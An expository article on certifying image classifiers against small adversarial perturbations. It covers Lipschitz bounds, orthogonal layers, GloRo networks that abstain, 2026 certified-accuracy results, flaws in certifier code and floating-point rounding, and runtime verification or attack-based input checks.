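The √2 comes from the smallest change in the scores that closes the margin. The top score falls by half the margin and a rival rises by the other half, which moves the list of scores by margin/√2. A perturbation of length s moves the list by at most L·s, so s must be at least margin/(L·√2) to produce a tie. In l-infinity the divisor is 2L and in l1 it is L, with L measured in the same norm.

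With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5/1.414, or about 0.354. That is above the usual l2 budget for CIFAR-10, which is 36/255, or about 0.141. Any image with a margin above 0.2 has a certificate at that budget. The budget is small, allowing a change of 36 levels in one colour value or about two-thirds of a level in each of the 3,072 values.

A large margin is not evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant, L, is also known. Brau and colleagues plot the margins of two networks around a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

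### Why the bound fails on ordinary networks

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives an upper bound on L and takes little computation. In the l2 norm, a linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weights can lengthen a vector. A ReLU layer's constant is 1.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two entries by 10 and the second by 0.1, a ReLU follows, and the next layer multiplies the first entry by 0.1 and the second by 10. The combined effect is only to replace negative entries with zero, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 100. The two would be equal only if both layers stretched the same direction most. With ten such blocks in a row, the product is 10²⁰ and the true constant is still 1. In tests reported in *Affine-Image Propagation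 for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026), the simple Lipschitz bound failed completely on networks whose training had not kept their constants small.

A single constant also has to cover the steepest place in the whole input space, so it seems looser than necessary for images elsewhere. Leino and colleagues prove that if a two-class network's local slopes are enough to certify a finite set of images at a budget ε, there is a function that certifies the same images at ε with a single constant. This function gives every input the label of the nearest image in the set, and its score is the input's distance to the nearest place where that label changes. The score has a constant of 1 everywhere. Images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, so each is more than ε from a change of label, and the single constant certifies them all. The theorem does not show that training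 will find such a function or that the function will label new images correctly.

### Layers that cannot stretch

Designers avoid a loose bound on the network's Lipschitz constant by using layers whose own constant is 1. Most use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Since these matrices stretch no direction more than another, the product of the layers' constants stays close to the network's true constant.

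One method adds a training penalty that pulls each matrix towards orthogonality, but the matrices end up only approximately orthogonal. Another computes an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted parameters. In two dimensions, for instance, the network could learn an angle and use the rotation by that angle, which preserves length for any angle. A third starts with orthogonal matrices and allows only training steps that keep them orthogonal.

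Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use the restricted steps in *LipNeXt*. They also prove that, when pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the other, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it merely shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign. Their network therefore uses shifts and orthogonal matrices instead of convolutions. Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

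A constant of 1 is not enough by itself, because ordinary training may leave the margins close to zero. A simple remedy is the loss

max(0, L·√2·ε − margin),

where the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. At a budget of 36/255 with L = 1, the target is 0.2. An image with a margin of 0.05 adds 0.15 to the loss, and one with a margin of 0.3 adds nothing.

### GloRo: a network with a "no answer" class

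Leino and colleagues build the decision to answer into the network. Their GloRo networks, short for "globally robust", have one extra score for "no answer". Let j be the class with the highest ordinary score, and let Kᵢⱼ be an upper bound on how much the gap between classes j and i can change per unit of distance. The extra score is

f₀(x) = max (fᵢ(x) + ε·Kᵢⱼ), over all classes i other than j.

For each class other than the top-scoring one, the network takes that class's score and adds the most that its gap to the top score could shrink within the perturbation budget. The network outputs the top class only if its score is higher than all of these sums, and otherwise rejects the input.

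Suppose classes A, B and C score 2.0, 1.4 and 1.3, and the constant is 3 for the gap between A and B and 8 for the gap between A and C. At a budget of 0.1, adding the budget times the constant to each lower score gives 1.7 for B and 2.1 for C. The extra score is the larger of these, 2.1, which exceeds A's 2.0, so the network gives no answer. Class C causes the refusal even though B is the runner-up. At a budget of 0.05, the sums are 1.55 and 1.7, both below 2.0, so the network answers A.

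Whenever the network gives an image a label, no other class can overtake the top class within ε of that image. The network therefore also meets the domain-wide definition for pairs of images up to 2ε apart. Suppose two such images both get a label. Their midpoint is within ε of each, so without the extra class, the network would give the midpoint the same label as both images. The two images must therefore have the same label. This holds for every such pair in the domain, including noise images, and requires no search.

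Training needs little change. It uses an ordinary loss and treats "no answer" as never correct, so the loss is low only if the network labels an image correctly with enough margin for a certificate. Large constants raise the "no answer" score, so training also reduces them. On CIFAR-10, the upper bound on the trained network's constant was 15.8, and a search showed that the true value was at least 11.0. For a network with ordinary training, the upper bound was several orders of magnitude larger.

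That CIFAR-10 network labelled 77.0% of test images correctly without the extra class, and 58.4% were both labelled correctly and certified at 36/255. It would therefore refuse 18.6% of the images despite labelling them correctly. Some of those refusals may have been unnecessary, because 69.2% of images kept the right label under a PGD attack. On MNIST, certified accuracy was 95.7% at an l2 budget of 0.3 and 62.8% at 1.58.

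Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds. Randomised smoothing certified more images, 64.2%, but took over ten hours and gave only a statistical guarantee.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds have improved considerably since GloRo. The table gives results from Hu and colleagues, all for l2 budgets. LiResNet is older than BRONet, which dates from 2025.

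| Images and budget | Network | Parameters | Accuracy, unaltered | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet, with generated training images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt, with generated training images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
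| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet, with generated training images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Larger networks help only if there is enough data. When LipNeXt was trained without generated images, enlarging it from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 but lowered it at 108/255, from 45.9% to 43.3%. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about five points of certified accuracy.

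The largest LipNeXt took the equivalent of 17.8 minutes on a machine with eight H100 processors for one pass through the ImageNet training images. Certifying an input still needs only a forward pass, but the network has two billion parameters.

The ImageNet results remain weak. The 2019 smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, higher than LipNeXt's 41.2% at a radius less than a third as large.

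Most existing networks have no useful bound of this kind. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a detector that estimates their Lipschitz constants instead. On ImageNet networks, it rejected at least 99% of adversarial examples but could certify the rejection for only 63% to 80% of them.

### When the program overstates the radius

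The certified radius is calculated by dividing by L, so a program that underestimates L overstates the radius. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found such an error in GloRo's published code. In an ordinarily trained MNIST network, they repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next. The network's behaviour stayed essentially the same, but the program computed tiny Lipschitz constants. The program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a budget of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that budget for 8,682 of the certified digits.

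The usual way of computing a spectral norm, the power method, also errs in the unsafe direction. It applies the matrix repeatedly to a starting vector, and its estimates rise towards the true value. For a matrix that stretches two perpendicular directions by 3 and 2, the spectral norm is 3, but the power method might give 2.55 and then 2.86. Gram iteration, which multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, approaches from above and gives 3.61 and then 3.14, so stopping it early makes the certificate smaller but leaves it valid.

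Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration in a certifier whose code they proved correct. Computing the constants took 20 minutes for a Fashion-MNIST network and hours for a CIFAR-10 one, but the certifier then took only about 8 milliseconds per image.

That proof still assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates caused by rounding. In three ordinary networks running at 32-bit precision, they appeared only at radii of about two millionths or less, and none appeared for test images at the standard budgets. At 16-bit precision, false certificates appeared at radii up to 0.009. LipNeXt trains at 16-bit precision, and Brau and colleagues warn that its constant therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole system.

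Someone who controls the weights can do more damage. Murray added a million to every unit in an MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect afterwards. In exact arithmetic the additions almost cancel, but the rounding errors remain. The certifier approved 9,549 test digits at a budget of 0.3, and for 24 of them a search found an image within the budget that the network labelled differently. On a CIFAR-10 network altered the same way, 7.9% of certificates were false. Murray then gave a check that also bounds the rounding error at every input within the budget, and it rejected all the certificates his searches had refuted.

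### Verifying or attacking each input

A system can also run a general verifier on each new image. In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) noticed that correctly labelled images usually have larger radii than mislabelled or adversarial ones. Strong attacks search for the smallest change, so they tend to stop just across the decision boundary, where the radius is tiny.

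One study used an incomplete verifier to reject any image for which it could not prove an l-infinity robustness radius of 0.01. On a convolutional MNIST network, with 100 images of each kind, this rejected every Carlini–Wagner example, 95% of fast-gradient images with changes of 0.1, 75% of ordinary mislabelled digits, and 3% of correctly labelled digits. Each check took about a quarter of a second, whereas a complete verifier took 11 seconds per check on a network of only 100 units.

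The method worked less well on CIFAR-10. The average proved radius was 0.0017 both for correctly labelled images and for fast-gradient images with changes of 0.1, so no threshold could separate the two groups well. An attacker who knows the method can also push an image further past the boundary, where its radius is larger. Liu and colleagues believe that such images are hard to find in an accurate network, but did not test this.

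For these networks, the midpoint argument does guarantee that two accepted images with different labels must be more than 0.02 apart. A smaller change therefore cannot turn one accepted answer into another, though a larger one might.

Marro and Lombardi propose running an attack on each new image instead. Their system, Counter-Attack, searches for a perturbation of size at most ε that changes the network's label, and flags the image if it finds one. If someone has altered an image x by at most ε to produce an image x′ that the network labels differently, then x is itself a differently labelled image within ε of x′. An exact search would therefore flag every such x′.

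An ordinary attack is much faster but can miss the perturbation, so Marro and Lombardi suggest combining it with a lower bound on the radius, which can prove an input safe.

In tests on small networks, the faster pool of attacks took about 0.7 seconds per image and overestimated the distance to the boundary only slightly on average. A system could allow for this error by also flagging images whose measured distance is slightly above ε. But the tests used ordinary images, and an attacker could look for images on which the pool overestimates the distance by much more.

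Marro and Lombardi also prove that, in the worst case, fooling an exact Counter-Attack with changes larger than ε is harder than running it. They expect much larger changes to succeed easily, so this result offers little practical protection against them.

### What a certified answer leaves open

None of these guarantees determines how often the system will answer. That rate has to be estimated from a sample of images, and it may fall when the system receives different kinds of images or when an attacker tries to cause refusals.

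Suppose LipNeXt, trained with generated images, refuses every CIFAR-10 image without a certificate at 36/255. It answers 81.7% of test images correctly, but a change of up to 36/255 could make it refuse some of them. Only images with a certificate at 72/255 are sure to keep their answer, because they still have a certified radius of at least 36/255 after the change. LipNeXt correctly classifies and certifies 68.6% of test images at 72/255.

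A substantial share of certified answers can be wrong. Tobler and colleagues' small CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 57.7%. Murray's figures imply that it had certificates for roughly 4,700 of the 10,000 test images and labelled about 3,600 of those correctly, so nearly a quarter of its certified answers were wrong.

The certificate covers only changes that are small in the chosen norm. Making every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image one level brighter is an l2 change of 0.217, which exceeds a radius of 36/255 (about 0.141). For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, the same brightening is an l2 change of 1.52, which exceeds even the larger radius of 1. Rotations and shifts can produce even larger l2 changes. The system will compute a new certificate for the brightened or rotated image, but that certificate does not guarantee that the image gets the same label as the original.
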